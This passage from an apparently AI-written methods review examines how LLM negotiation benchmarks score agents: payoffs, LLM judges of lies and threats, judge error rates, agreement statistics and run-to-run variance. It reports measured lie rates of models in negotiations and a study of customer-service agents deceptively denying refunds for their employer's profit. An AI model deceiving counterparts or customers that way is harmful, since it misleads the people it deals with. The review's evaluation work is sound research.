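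Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of separate test for skills that a task requires but isn't meant to measure, including following an output format. Without such a test, the buy-and-sell results are better described as measuring an unknown mixture of general capability, role-play and bargaining.

### Binding offers remove one source of doubt

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, GPT-4o reads every round to extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer has accepted, so each payoff depends on how GPT-4o interprets the conversation. The bilateral-trade benchmark avoids this dependence by recording offers and acceptances separately from chat.

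Bergemann and colleagues use these records to score separately whether the agent respects its limit, what share of the surplus it gets, and how often the pair reaches a deal. They acknowledge that each kind of failure can be interpreted in two ways. A seller that accepts 35 for an item that cost 40 has made a bad bargain, but it has also disobeyed an explicit instruction never to sell at a loss. A precise record of the offer doesn't show whether weak bargaining or weak instruction-following caused the mistake.

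The models' offers show that they used different strategies. As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, compared with 1.97 to 2.14 times for the others, and then conceded faster than any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer and got the smallest share of the surplus (24.3%), yet it also had the lowest deal rate (86.4%).

The prompt advised the models to open aggressively, so this apparent difference in bargaining skill may partly reflect o3 being better at following instructions. Rerunning the tournament without that advice would show how much of o3's lead remains.

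There is some convergent evidence that o3 is skilled at claiming value, since it was also the strongest model on price in *The Automated but Risky Game*, both as a buyer and as a seller. Its deal rates differed between the two studies, though. It had the highest deal rate in both roles in the bilateral-trade tournament, but in the consumer study its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget level. At least for this model, value claiming was more consistent across the two benchmarks than the ability to close deals.

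### TERMS-Bench and the limits of deal rate

*TERMS-Bench* uses a simulated counterpart whose rules are all known, so researchers can look for the reasons behind an agent's low payoff. The counterpart has a hidden reservation value, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. It never accepts an offer beyond its reservation value. Within that limit, it is more likely to accept when the offer is better, its own urgency is higher or the deadline is closer.

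If the simulated negotiator doesn't accept or walk away, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its limit, with some random noise. A seller that last asked for 60, has a limit of 40 and concedes a quarter of the distance would next ask for about 55. GPT-5.2 then puts the decision into words but can't change it.

The agents are 13 language models and three simple rules that, with each offer, concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their own limit. Each agent plays 1,800 negotiations. A third have an ordinary overlap between the two sides' limits, a third have an overlap and a more urgent counterpart, and a third have no worthwhile deal. Six types of counterpart differ in how strongly they react to the agent and how much their messages reveal. The table shows a selection of results. "Error about counterpart" measures how far the agent's stated guesses about the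 counterpart's hidden traits are from the truth, so lower is better.

| Agent | Deals when worthwhile | Share of surplus in deals | Share with impasses as zero | Error about counterpart | Negotiations with a critical violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
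| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Rule conceding 30% | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% | – | 0% |

Doubao and a one-line formula that does not understand language have the highest deal rates. Deal rate barely separates the models, because all of them except GPT-4o mini close more than 95% of the worthwhile deals. Their shares of the surplus differ much more. Grok 4.20 makes the best guesses about its counterparts but ranks only ninth of 13 on surplus, so understanding a counterpart and profiting from that understanding also seem to be different skills.

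To find out where agents lose value, the researchers told them the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden traits in one condition and the traits themselves in another. They compared the results with those of a calculated strategy that is close to the best possible against this simulator. GPT-4o mini still had 98% of its shortfall when it knew the traits, so its main problem was deciding how to use them. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the probabilities but had no shortfall when it knew the traits. Its shortfall without them is hardly a flaw in the model, since no real negotiator gets to see the other side's limit.

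The words also affected results, in an unexpected direction. All 13 models got less of the surplus from counterparts whose messages gave away their stance than from those whose messages revealed little, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that warm messages led agents to concede too much. An exam score probably wouldn't reveal this weakness, so this result is some evidence that the benchmark measures more than general capability.

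However, the simulator leaves out a large part of negotiation. Its decisions depend on prices, timing, its hidden traits and how the agent has been conceding, so persuasive arguments have no effect on them. Price is also the only issue to settle, so there is no value creation to measure. When the researchers replaced the invented prices with ones based on 831 Amazon products, the ranking of eleven models stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This shows the results don't depend on one set of prices, but it is weak convergent evidence because both versions use the same simulator.

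### When payoffs are enough

A firm choosing an agent might reply that it cares about payoffs. If o3 gets better prices because it follows instructions carefully, the firm still benefits. On this view, separating bargaining ability from general capability has no practical use.

This reply holds when the firm is choosing between agents for a job very similar to the test, and the payoff formula counts everything the firm would gain or lose. The formula has to include impasses and bad deals, and hopeless negotiations have to be about as common in the test as in the firm's business. A commercial version of *TERMS-Bench* comes closer to meeting these conditions by adding resale values and costs. Over the same 192 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 and the best fixed rule earned $48,776. GPT-4o mini lost money on 32.6% of the deals it closed. Regardless of which ability these scores reflect,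 a firm with similar costs and suppliers would have good reason to prefer Opus 4.6.

Even then, an average can hide something a small business would want to know, such as the risk of bankruptcy. In the main test, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 have almost the same average share of the surplus, at 60.6% and 60.1%. In a version where each agent manages a cash balance over a series of deals, GPT-5.5 survived every session, while Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in one of four and ended with far less money on average. Four sessions are too few for a confident conclusion about Grok.

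A model's payoff in one game is weak support for broader claims about its negotiating ability. A high score in a price game, for example, is poor evidence that the model will find good trade-offs in an employment contract. A developer also can't easily tell from the score whether to fix the model's arithmetic, its reading of the other side or its willingness to walk away.

Payoffs from single deals also leave out future business, which is one argument for using several outcome measures, as the MIT competition did. In the invented example, Firm took 75% of the surplus of 12 and left its counterparts 3. If that split leads them to take their business elsewhere next year, Firm's client will lose money that the benchmark doesn't count.

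## Scoring by programs and by language-model judges

Once a deal is recorded, a program can calculate what each side gained and whether either accepted less than its reservation value, but it can't determine whether the seller lied to get the deal. That requires reading the conversation, and because there are often thousands to read, researchers usually use an LLM judge.

Some behaviour involves both arithmetic and language. In the 40/60 game, a program can check whether the price was 50, but not whether either side argued that an even split was fair. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had pairs of agents talk and then buy from a shared pool of resources. If they ask for more than the pool holds between them, both get nothing. Their judge records a fairness appeal only when an agent uses the language of fairness to support a plan, so an equal split agreed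 without comment doesn't count. It records a threat only when an agent applies coercive pressure. "If we both take six, we both get nothing" could be a threat or a reminder of the rules, and a program can't tell which from the numbers.

### Programs can misread a deal

At the end of a *PieArena* negotiation, each agent writes out the agreed terms in a fixed format, and a program checks the format and compares the two versions. Most models nearly always produced valid output, but Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 did so only 68.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 61.9%. Often the terms were correct and the model had merely added an explanation. The program evidently recovered many of these deals anyway, because the lowest deal rates in the benchmark (78.9% and 84.3%) belong to other models. A stricter program would have recorded impasses, and both Claude models would have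 scored lower without bargaining any worse. (For a firm whose ordering system rejects such output, of course, the lost deals would be real.)

A lenient parser can make the opposite mistake and treat a passing remark as an offer. In their sessions with human negotiators, Zhu and colleagues avoided this by having one side send the terms in a fixed format and counting the deal only if the other side sent back the same terms.

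Agents' own reports of what they earned would be an unreliable basis for scoring, because some models often calculate incorrectly. On *PieArena*'s measure of computation accuracy, GPT-5.2 scored 100%, but Grok 3 scored 15.3% and GPT-4.1 scored 5.4%.

### What counts as a lie

A seller's claim that "I can't go below 52" is false if its limit is 40 and true if its limit is 52. A judge that reads only the transcript doesn't see the limit and has to guess from what happens next. If the seller later accepts 48, the judge may notice the contradiction, but if the seller holds out and gets 55, the transcript contains no evidence that the claim was false. Counts of bluffs based only on transcripts will therefore tend to miss the ones that worked, and a firm bargainer will look more honest than one that gives in.

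*PieArena*'s lie judge receives both sides' private instructions and treats them as the only facts. It counts three kinds of false statement: invented facts used as leverage (such as a boss who won't approve the price), false claims about the agent's own limits or alternatives, and false claims about the rules. It doesn't count preferences, vague remarks or arithmetic mistakes. A seller that can accept less than 52 is lying if it says "I can't go below 52", but not if it says "I'd hate to go below 52". The judge could also count it as a lie when a seller justifies its price by calling a lamp "barely used", simply because the instructions never mentioned the lamp's condition.

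The benchmark also shows how a judge can miss lies when it doesn't see the private instructions. A second judge rates each negotiator's reputation, including its integrity, from the transcript and role labels alone. It is told to score integrity no higher than 35 out of 100 for clear deception. GPT-5.2 has one of the highest lie rates, at about 34 lies per 100 messages, or roughly two in a full-length negotiation, but it also has one of the two best reputation scores. These results don't strictly conflict, because integrity is only one of five qualities in the reputation score, but the most likely explanation is that the reputation judge accepted many false statements as true.

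Definitions of deception from other settings don't always suit negotiation. *DECOR* (2026), an audit of deception by language models, distinguishes falsification, concealment (leaving out important risks) and equivocation (hiding problems behind vague wording). A seller who conceals its minimum price is doing what its client wants, but one who conceals a cracked engine may be committing fraud. A benchmark that counted both as deception would label every competent seller deceptive.

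A false statement may also be an honest mistake. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer-service agents whose employer would profit from denying refunds. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the agent a neutral question about what the customer is owed, and they score it for deception only if it answers correctly. The judge must also quote the false claim exactly, and a program checks that the quote appears in the transcript. An arena could ask each seller for its minimum price before the talks begin. Otherwise, a seller that misreads its limit as 52 and says so would be scored as lying.

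In the same test, the judge is given the customer's record but not the agent's private instructions, so it can't conclude that the agent lied just because the agent had a motive to. The equivalent in a price game would be to give the judge both reservation values but withhold any instruction that told a negotiator to be ruthless.

The judge also needs earlier messages, because it can't detect a contradiction between two messages unless it has read both. In *LH-Deception* (2025), a simulation of long interactions, a judge with the full history found more deception than one that read a single step, though the extra findings aren't necessarily correct.

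### Two models that bluff equally often

Even with a clear definition, a judge will miss some bluffs and see others that aren't there. Its sensitivity is the share of negotiations with a bluff that it flags. Its specificity is the share of negotiations without a bluff that it correctly leaves alone. Together with the true rate, they determine the tactic frequency that a benchmark will publish:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

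Suppose two models each bluff in 5% of negotiations. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.95 for Model A and 0.98 for Model B. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 negotiations by each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations with a bluff | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly | 45 | 45 |
| Negotiations without a bluff | 950 | 950 |
| Flagged wrongly | 47.5 | 19 |
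| Apparent bluff rate | 9.25% | 6.4% |

Model A appears to bluff about 45% more often than Model B, although they behave identically. More than half of the negotiations that the judge flags for Model A contain no bluff. When a tactic is rare, most negotiations don't contain it, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many errors.

A judge could easily have different specificities for two models. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of honest messages, whichever model wrote them, and the errors are independent. A model that closes its deals in four messages would be falsely flagged in 2% of negotiations, and a model that takes ten messages would be falsely flagged in 4.9%. These are almost exactly the false-alarm rates in the example, and the difference between them comes entirely from the number of messages.

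If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected bluffing rate is (0.0925 − 0.05)/0.85 = 5% for Model A and (0.064 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5% for Model B. The correction has to use separate error rates for each model. If it used the average specificity of 0.965 for both, the corrected rates would be 6.6% and 3.4%, and Model A would appear to bluff about twice as often as Model B.

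Estimating these error rates requires people to label a large sample of negotiations without knowing the judge's answers. A random 200 negotiations by Model A would include only about ten with a bluff. If the judge identified nine of them, its sensitivity could plausibly be from about 56% to almost 100%. The other 190 would give the specificity to within about three percentage points, which is too imprecise to distinguish 95% from 98%. Estimating it to within one point would require about 1,800 negotiations without a bluff for each model. Errors in specificity matter more here, because each percentage point of error shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 points.

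Sampling flagged and unflagged negotiations separately is more efficient. For Model A, people would find real bluffs in about 49% of the flagged negotiations and 0.55% of the rest, so the overall rate would be 9.25% × 49% + 90.75% × 0.55%, again about 5%. They would still have to read hundreds of unflagged negotiations to find a few missed bluffs.

How often a judge's flags are correct depends on how common deception is in the data. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how confidence relates to deception in language models, compares a judge's labels with the majority view of human annotators. The judge flagged 88.9% of the deceptive responses and correctly left 88.6% of the others unflagged. The annotator majority agreed with 94.4% of its flags, but these figures imply that about two thirds of the responses were deceptive. At the same error rates, if only 5% of negotiations contained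 deception, the judge would flag 15.3% of them, and only 29% of its flags would be correct.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Many studies report how often the judge and a human gave the same label, but this rate is a poor measure of how well the judge detects rare tactics. If 5% of negotiations contain a bluff, a judge that never reports a bluff agrees with a perfect human reader 95% of the time. The judge that caught 90% of Model A's bluffs agrees slightly less often, at 94.75%.

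Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by subtracting the agreement that two readers would reach by chance, given how often each uses the label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge that never reports a bluff gets 0, while the one reading Model A's negotiations gets 0.61. With the same sensitivity and specificity, this second judge would get 0.85 if half of the negotiations contained a bluff and 0.25 if only 1% did. A low kappa can therefore mean that the judge is inaccurate or that the tactic is rare.

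Some researchers prefer statistics that depend less on how common a label is. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion and sycophancy in voice conversations, found kappas that were zero, negative or undefined for some labels despite high raw agreement. It also reports PABAK, an adjusted statistic that equals twice the agreement minus one for a yes-or-no label. For sycophancy, agreement was 94.7%, PABAK 0.90 and kappa 0.64. The judge that never reports a bluff would also get a PABAK of 0.90, and it would get 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, another common alternative to kappa. These statistics avoid penalising a good judge because a label is rare, but they can also give a high score to a judge that detects nothing. A reader would learn more from the number of bluffs that people found and how many of those the judge caught.

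Yao and colleagues' results for threats show that a good kappa can depend on very few cases. They compared their judge with human labels on 40 rounds and got a kappa of 0.79. People found threats in two of those rounds (5%) and the judge in three (7.5%). The kappa implies that the judge caught both threats and raised one false alarm. If it had missed one of the two and still raised the false alarm, kappa would have been 0.47.

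The judge raised one false alarm in 38 rounds without a threat, a rate of 2.6%. It reported threats in 2.4% of all 2,880 rounds in the study, slightly fewer than a judge with that false-alarm rate would be expected to report if no agent had ever made a threat. The true rate could be far lower, because the estimate comes from a single false alarm, but the human check can't rule out that most of the reported threats are errors.

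The judge received the outcome of each round along with the conversation, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message as a threat when the talks had failed. It flagged more threats in rounds where the agents asked for too much (4.2%) than in rounds with the best joint result (1.5%). The difference might reflect real threats, this bias, or both.

### How closely judges match people

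SOTOPIA, a 2023 test of social interaction between agents, used GPT-4 as a judge. Agreement figures from that time are mostly of historical interest because the judge models have changed. The table gives more recent results for multi-turn transcripts, from the studies above and two others. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) labelled messages between players of a board game about alliances, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) studied deception in a simulated social game. In the table, *r* is an ordinary correlation between counts of lies.

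| Study | What the judge labelled | Human-labelled sample | Judge and humans | Humans with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Lies in negotiations | 96 transcripts | *r* = 0.21 to 0.76, depending on the judge | *r* = 0.64 |
| Yao and colleagues | Eight behaviours in resource negotiations | 40 rounds | kappa = 0.30 to 0.79, depending on the label | – |
| Li and colleagues | Eight tactics in Diplomacy | 128 messages | Moderate on average | AC1 = 0.68 |
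| *LH-Deception* | Deception in long interactions | 155 rounds | kappa = 0.73 | – |
| *Lies We Can See* | Deceptive acts in a social game | 48 game logs | kappa = 0.71 | kappa = 0.79 |

Language-model judges often agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other, but people don't agree all that well, so this is a modest standard. Human agreement also varies by subject. Two experts who labelled responses for *DECOR* had a kappa of 0.84 overall but only 0.55 on scenarios about education. The samples are also smaller than they look, because the 155 rounds in *LH-Deception* come from ten interactions and Yao and colleagues' 40 rounds come from ten games.

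For *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had eight models judge the same negotiations. The models' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was low for lies (0.33) and higher for reputation (0.53). Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it can handle many judges and numerical scores. GPT-5's lie counts correlated best with the average of two human annotators, at 0.755. Claude Opus 4.5's correlation was only 0.247, although it was the second-best of the eight at scoring reputation. A model that seems to be a good judge overall may therefore be a poor choice for a particular label.

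Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge for all the published lie rates. This was sensible, but GPT-5's correlation with the annotators is better evidence for the models' ranking than for their exact lie rates. A judge that counted exactly twice as many lies as the annotators in every transcript would still correlate perfectly with them. The correlation therefore can't confirm that Gemini 3 Pro told about 40 lies per 100 messages rather than 20 or 60, but it does make it more credible that Gemini lied more than Grok 4.

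### Length, model family and instructions

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cites research that found language-model judges biased by the position and length of an answer, and towards their own output. A judge that prefers longer answers may rate a talkative negotiator as more cooperative, and the negotiator's additional messages would also cause extra false alarms.

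Zhu and colleagues tested for favouritism by comparing how each judge scored its own model family with how the other judges scored the same transcripts. The direction of the bias varied. GPT judges counted 6.3 more lies per 100 messages from GPT models than other judges did, while the Grok judge counted 7.8 fewer from Grok models and the Claude judge 3.4 fewer from Claude models. GPT judges also scored their own family's reputation 1.3 points higher on a 100-point scale than other judges did.

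When the researchers removed all same-family scores, no model moved more than two places, and they consider the effects small. The effects are small compared with the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, but some other gaps are much narrower. The published lie rates, judged by GPT-5, are 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 31.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-5 is as harsh on its own family as the GPT judges were on average, GPT-5.2's true rate could be the lower of the two. On reputation, which GPT-5.2 judged, GPT-5 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.9 points, less than the bonus that GPT judges gave their own family.

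A judge's instructions can also change its results. Yao and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, given general instructions, with Claude Opus 4.6, given more specialised ones, on three of their labels.

| Behaviour | Humans | Gemini, general instructions | Opus, specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreating to a safe but worse plan | 42.5% | 20.0% (kappa 0.40) | 47.5% (kappa 0.70) |
| Repairing a misunderstanding | 15.0% | 47.5% (kappa 0.12) | 40.0% (kappa 0.30) |
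| Volunteering private information | 50.0% | 67.5% (kappa 0.25) | 72.5% (kappa 0.45) |

The recorded frequency of retreats more than doubled on the same 40 rounds. Because the model and the instructions changed together, the comparison doesn't show which caused the increase. For volunteered information, kappa improved while the recorded frequency moved further from the human figure. Better agreement on individual rounds therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate tactic frequency.

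Li and colleagues tested the effect of instructions more directly by giving the same small judges different prompts. Agreement with experts was lowest when the prompt only listed the tactics. Adding the definitions and decision rules written for human annotators increased agreement, and adding examples increased it most. The judges labeled apologies and compliments easily but still had difficulty with statements of personal thoughts.

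In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tested different wordings of a judge's prompt on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average rating. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but Messing's prompts all kept the same scoring rules, while Li and colleagues added definitions and examples. Together, the results suggest that including a definition in the prompt matters much more than how it is phrased.

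The choice among Messing's three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular responses for another 16.7%, so error bars based on a single judge's scores are too narrow. Averaging several judges reduces this kind of error but doesn't remove a mistake they all share, such as reading a formatting failure as a leaked secret, which happened in the Scoreable Games.

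### CrucibleBench and a fall of six places

In CrucibleBench, agents play alone in a small text-based world, where they try to win the trust of computer-controlled characters or identify one in disguise. It is not a negotiation benchmark, but it is relevant because its creators recalculated their ranking with less input from the judge. Davisb135, one of the creators, writes in *Can a MUD evaluate LLMs?* that the overall score had four parts, two of which relied heavily on a language-model classifier. When the team removed those two parts, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from third to ninth.

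The team also had a second judge label the same behaviour. The two judges agreed on 22% to 85% of cases, depending on the model being judged. For one type of behaviour, kappa was 0.04. An average over all the models would have hidden that the labels were much less reliable for some models than for others.

Gemini moved six places when the team removed parts of the score. The team did not rescore those parts with the second judge, so the move does not show the effect of changing judges. Gemini may have been better at the social skills those parts were meant to measure. The classifier belongs to the same model family as Gemini, but Davisb135 says this does not prove bias. The team used only 50 runs per model and no human raters, and the top models' uncertainty ranges overlap.

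The classifier's labels also changed how far the characters trusted the player, so removing its scores afterwards can't undo its effect on the games. *The Automated but Risky Game* has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o decides during each negotiation whether the buyer has accepted. *PieArena*'s judges read the transcripts only after the talks have ended, and its main ranking uses payoffs alone, so the judges' errors can't change the talks or the ranking.

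## Run-to-run randomness and how many negotiations are needed

Even if a program records every payoff correctly, the same two agents will reach different deals when a researcher reruns the tournament. The more those deals vary, the more negotiations a benchmark needs to distinguish a real gap between two models from chance.

### Why the same agents reach different deals

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the likelier tokens even more likely to be drawn. Repeated runs of a negotiation often differ even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token and should produce the same text each time.

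Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how rounding can make a model's output vary from run to run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. An agent's next word can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

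An AI lab sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, this fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which can also repeat the random draws at higher temperatures. Researchers who use a commercial model on its provider's servers generally can't install either fix.

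In a negotiation, each agent responds to what the other has just written, so a small difference near the start can affect everything after it. Opening offers matter a great deal. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) compares buyers that reasoned in two different ways before bargaining. One group's opening offers were lower by 3.74% of the list price. Those buyers then raised their offers by more, but their final prices were still lower by 1.95% of the list price, so about half of the initial difference survived. If random differences carry over at the same rate, a seller in the 40/60 game that happens to open at 70 in one run and 62 in another would end up with prices about 4 apart, or 20 percentage points of the surplus. (The comparison covers only assignments where both groups reached a deal in all three repeats, so it doesn't show whether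 low opening offers caused more impasses.)

An extreme opening offer influences some models more than others. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a negotiation over an apartment in which the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. After the seller opened at $2,850, a GPT-4o buyer settled at $2,400 and an o1 buyer at $1,950. o1 got the lower price in 35 of the 50 cases the researchers examined. Random variation in opening offers probably affects GPT-4o's payoffs more than o1's. If so, the two models would need different numbers of runs for equally precise averages.

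Speaking order adds further variation. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer. In the Scoreable Games, the speaking order is random and agents see only recent messages, so luck partly determines which arguments SportCo can still see when it writes the final deal. In a two-party game, researchers can remove this variation by having each side open equally often. The effect of order isn't always large. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the patience stated in the agents' instructions explained 90% of the differences in surplus division that the design produced. Who proposed first, the models' capability and the buyer's type together explained the other 10%.

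Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise. Suppose an agent at its usual temperature accepts an offer in 60% of runs. At zero it might accept every time, and the benchmark would report 100%. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature to zero removes the variation between repeated answers but triples the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

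### 80% of ten runs and 55% of twenty

GPT-4o mini passed the base Scoreable Game in eight of ten runs for García and colleagues and in 11 of 20 for Carrasco Pollo and colleagues. To see how much these results reveal about the model's true success rate, one can calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The textbook version adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which for eight out of ten gives 55% to 105%. The Wilson interval avoids such impossible values. For an observed rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, it is

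[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

This gives about 49–94% for the first team and 34–74% for the second. A true rate of 65% would fit both results. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.25, so two teams with the same true rate would get results at least this unusual about one time in four. The results are therefore compatible, but they are weak evidence of agreement because the true rates could differ by as much as 50 points.

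Chance is a less convincing explanation for Game 3, where the same model passed 1 of 10 runs by the first team and 11 of 20 by the second. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so differences in the teams' prompts or code are a more likely cause.

Telling apart two models with true rates of 55% and 65% takes far more runs than either team used. Miller gives a formula for the sample size, which for independent runs of a single game becomes

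runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Detecting a gap between success rates of 55% and 65% takes about 373 runs per model. With 20 runs each, a study would detect that gap only about one time in ten, and the worse model would come out ahead about one time in five. The better model would need a success rate of about 91% for 20 runs each to give an 80% chance of detecting its difference from a 55% model.

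*evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, makes the same point about benchmarks in general, that a model's score can change between two runs by more than the published gap between two models.

### Negotiations that share a scenario

The calculation above treats every run as independent, which is reasonable for a claim about one fixed game. A claim about bargaining in general also depends on the choice of games. If a scenario happens to be easy, all 50 runs of it will tend to go well, so the later runs add less information than the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent negotiations that would give the same precision:

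effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the total number of negotiations, *m* is the number per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same scenario. With 1,000 negotiations, 50 for each of 20 scenarios, and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.9, or about 170. For a success rate of 55%, the standard error is then 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if all the negotiations were independent. More runs of the same 20 scenarios would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20/0.1 = 200. Running 200 scenarios five times each would also take 1,000 negotiations but would raise the effective sample size to about 714.

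The correlation, ρ, may be higher than 0.1. Based on the success rates that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues published for five games, ρ is about 0.08 for GPT-4o mini, 0.28 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.33 for Mistral-Small. These estimates are rough because there are only five games and two of them share score sheets. At 0.33, the 1,000 negotiations would provide only about as much information as 58 independent ones. Mistral-Small's average success rate of 41% over 100 runs has a standard error of 4.9 points if the runs are independent, but 13.8 points when calculated from the spread among the games.

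Miller found the same problem in ordinary exams. For DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, the standard error roughly tripled when he accounted for the shared passages. This is equivalent to losing about eight ninths of the sample.

He also shows why repeating the same questions soon stops helping much. In his example with yes-or-no scores and evenly spread difficulty, running each question twice reduces the variance of the average by a third, and running it four times halves it. More repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark still needs some repeats, because a researcher who runs each scenario only once can't tell a hard scenario from an unlucky conversation.

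Results from negotiations with the same opponent are also correlated. The bilateral-trade tournament used 600 listings, but its ranking score counts only the 400 where a worthwhile deal exists. Each seller negotiated over those 400 with five buyers, for a total of 2,000 negotiations. If results have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error of a seller's score is about 0.6 points when all negotiations are treated as independent. A correlation of only 0.02 between results with the same buyer would raise it to about 1.7 points. Correcting for this correlation is necessary if the five buyers represent all the buyers a seller might meet, but not if the claim is only about those five.

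### Why more items don't fix a single prompt or judge

Messing extends this reasoning to every choice in an evaluation. He treats a score as the sum of an overall average and separate effects for the item (a test question or case), the prompt's wording, the temperature and the language model, which may be the judge or the model under test. He also includes interactions, such as a judge that is strict only about certain items, and the noise that remains when nothing changes between runs.

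The purpose of the split is to predict how precise a different design would be. Leaving out the temperature terms, the variance of the average score is

item/*N* + prompt/*V* + judge/*M* + (item × prompt)/*NV* + (item × judge)/*NM* + (prompt × judge)/*VM* + noise/*NVMR*

Each name stands for the variance from that source, and "×" marks an interaction. *N*, *V* and *M* are the numbers of items, prompts and judges, and *R* is the number of repeats. With one prompt and one judge, adding items reduces every term except prompt, judge and prompt × judge. For example, if the only judge scores 5 points too low on average, increasing the number of items from 100 to 100,000 won't reduce that error.

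Messing demonstrated this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. He had three judge models score the matches with five prompts and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. The usual 95% interval from a single combination contained the target reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. As the sample grew, the interval narrowed around that combination's own average instead of the target. (The target is itself an average of judges' scores, so this experiment tests precision and doesn't show that the judges were right.)

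The largest source of error depends on the task. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance of the average in two other tests.

| Source | AILuminate (safety, scored by judges) | MMLU (multiple choice, scored by answer key) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20.8%, within categories | 79.9% |
| Choice of judge | 43.8% | – |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | – |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | – |
| Models under test, including item × model | – | 17.2% |
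| All prompt effects | – | 2.7% |

Temperature alone and prompt wording alone each had a negligible effect on the safety test. The small share for prompts on MMLU depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth version that omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

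For the safety test, the model predicts that using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The best reallocation of the original budget would cut the standard error by just 9%.

These percentages can't be applied directly to bargaining, because none of the tests had two agents responding to each other. Messing recommends a small pilot study to estimate them for each new task. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded his salary for the work, though the results are unfavorable to a benchmark that relies on a single judge.

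### Dividing up 1,000 negotiations

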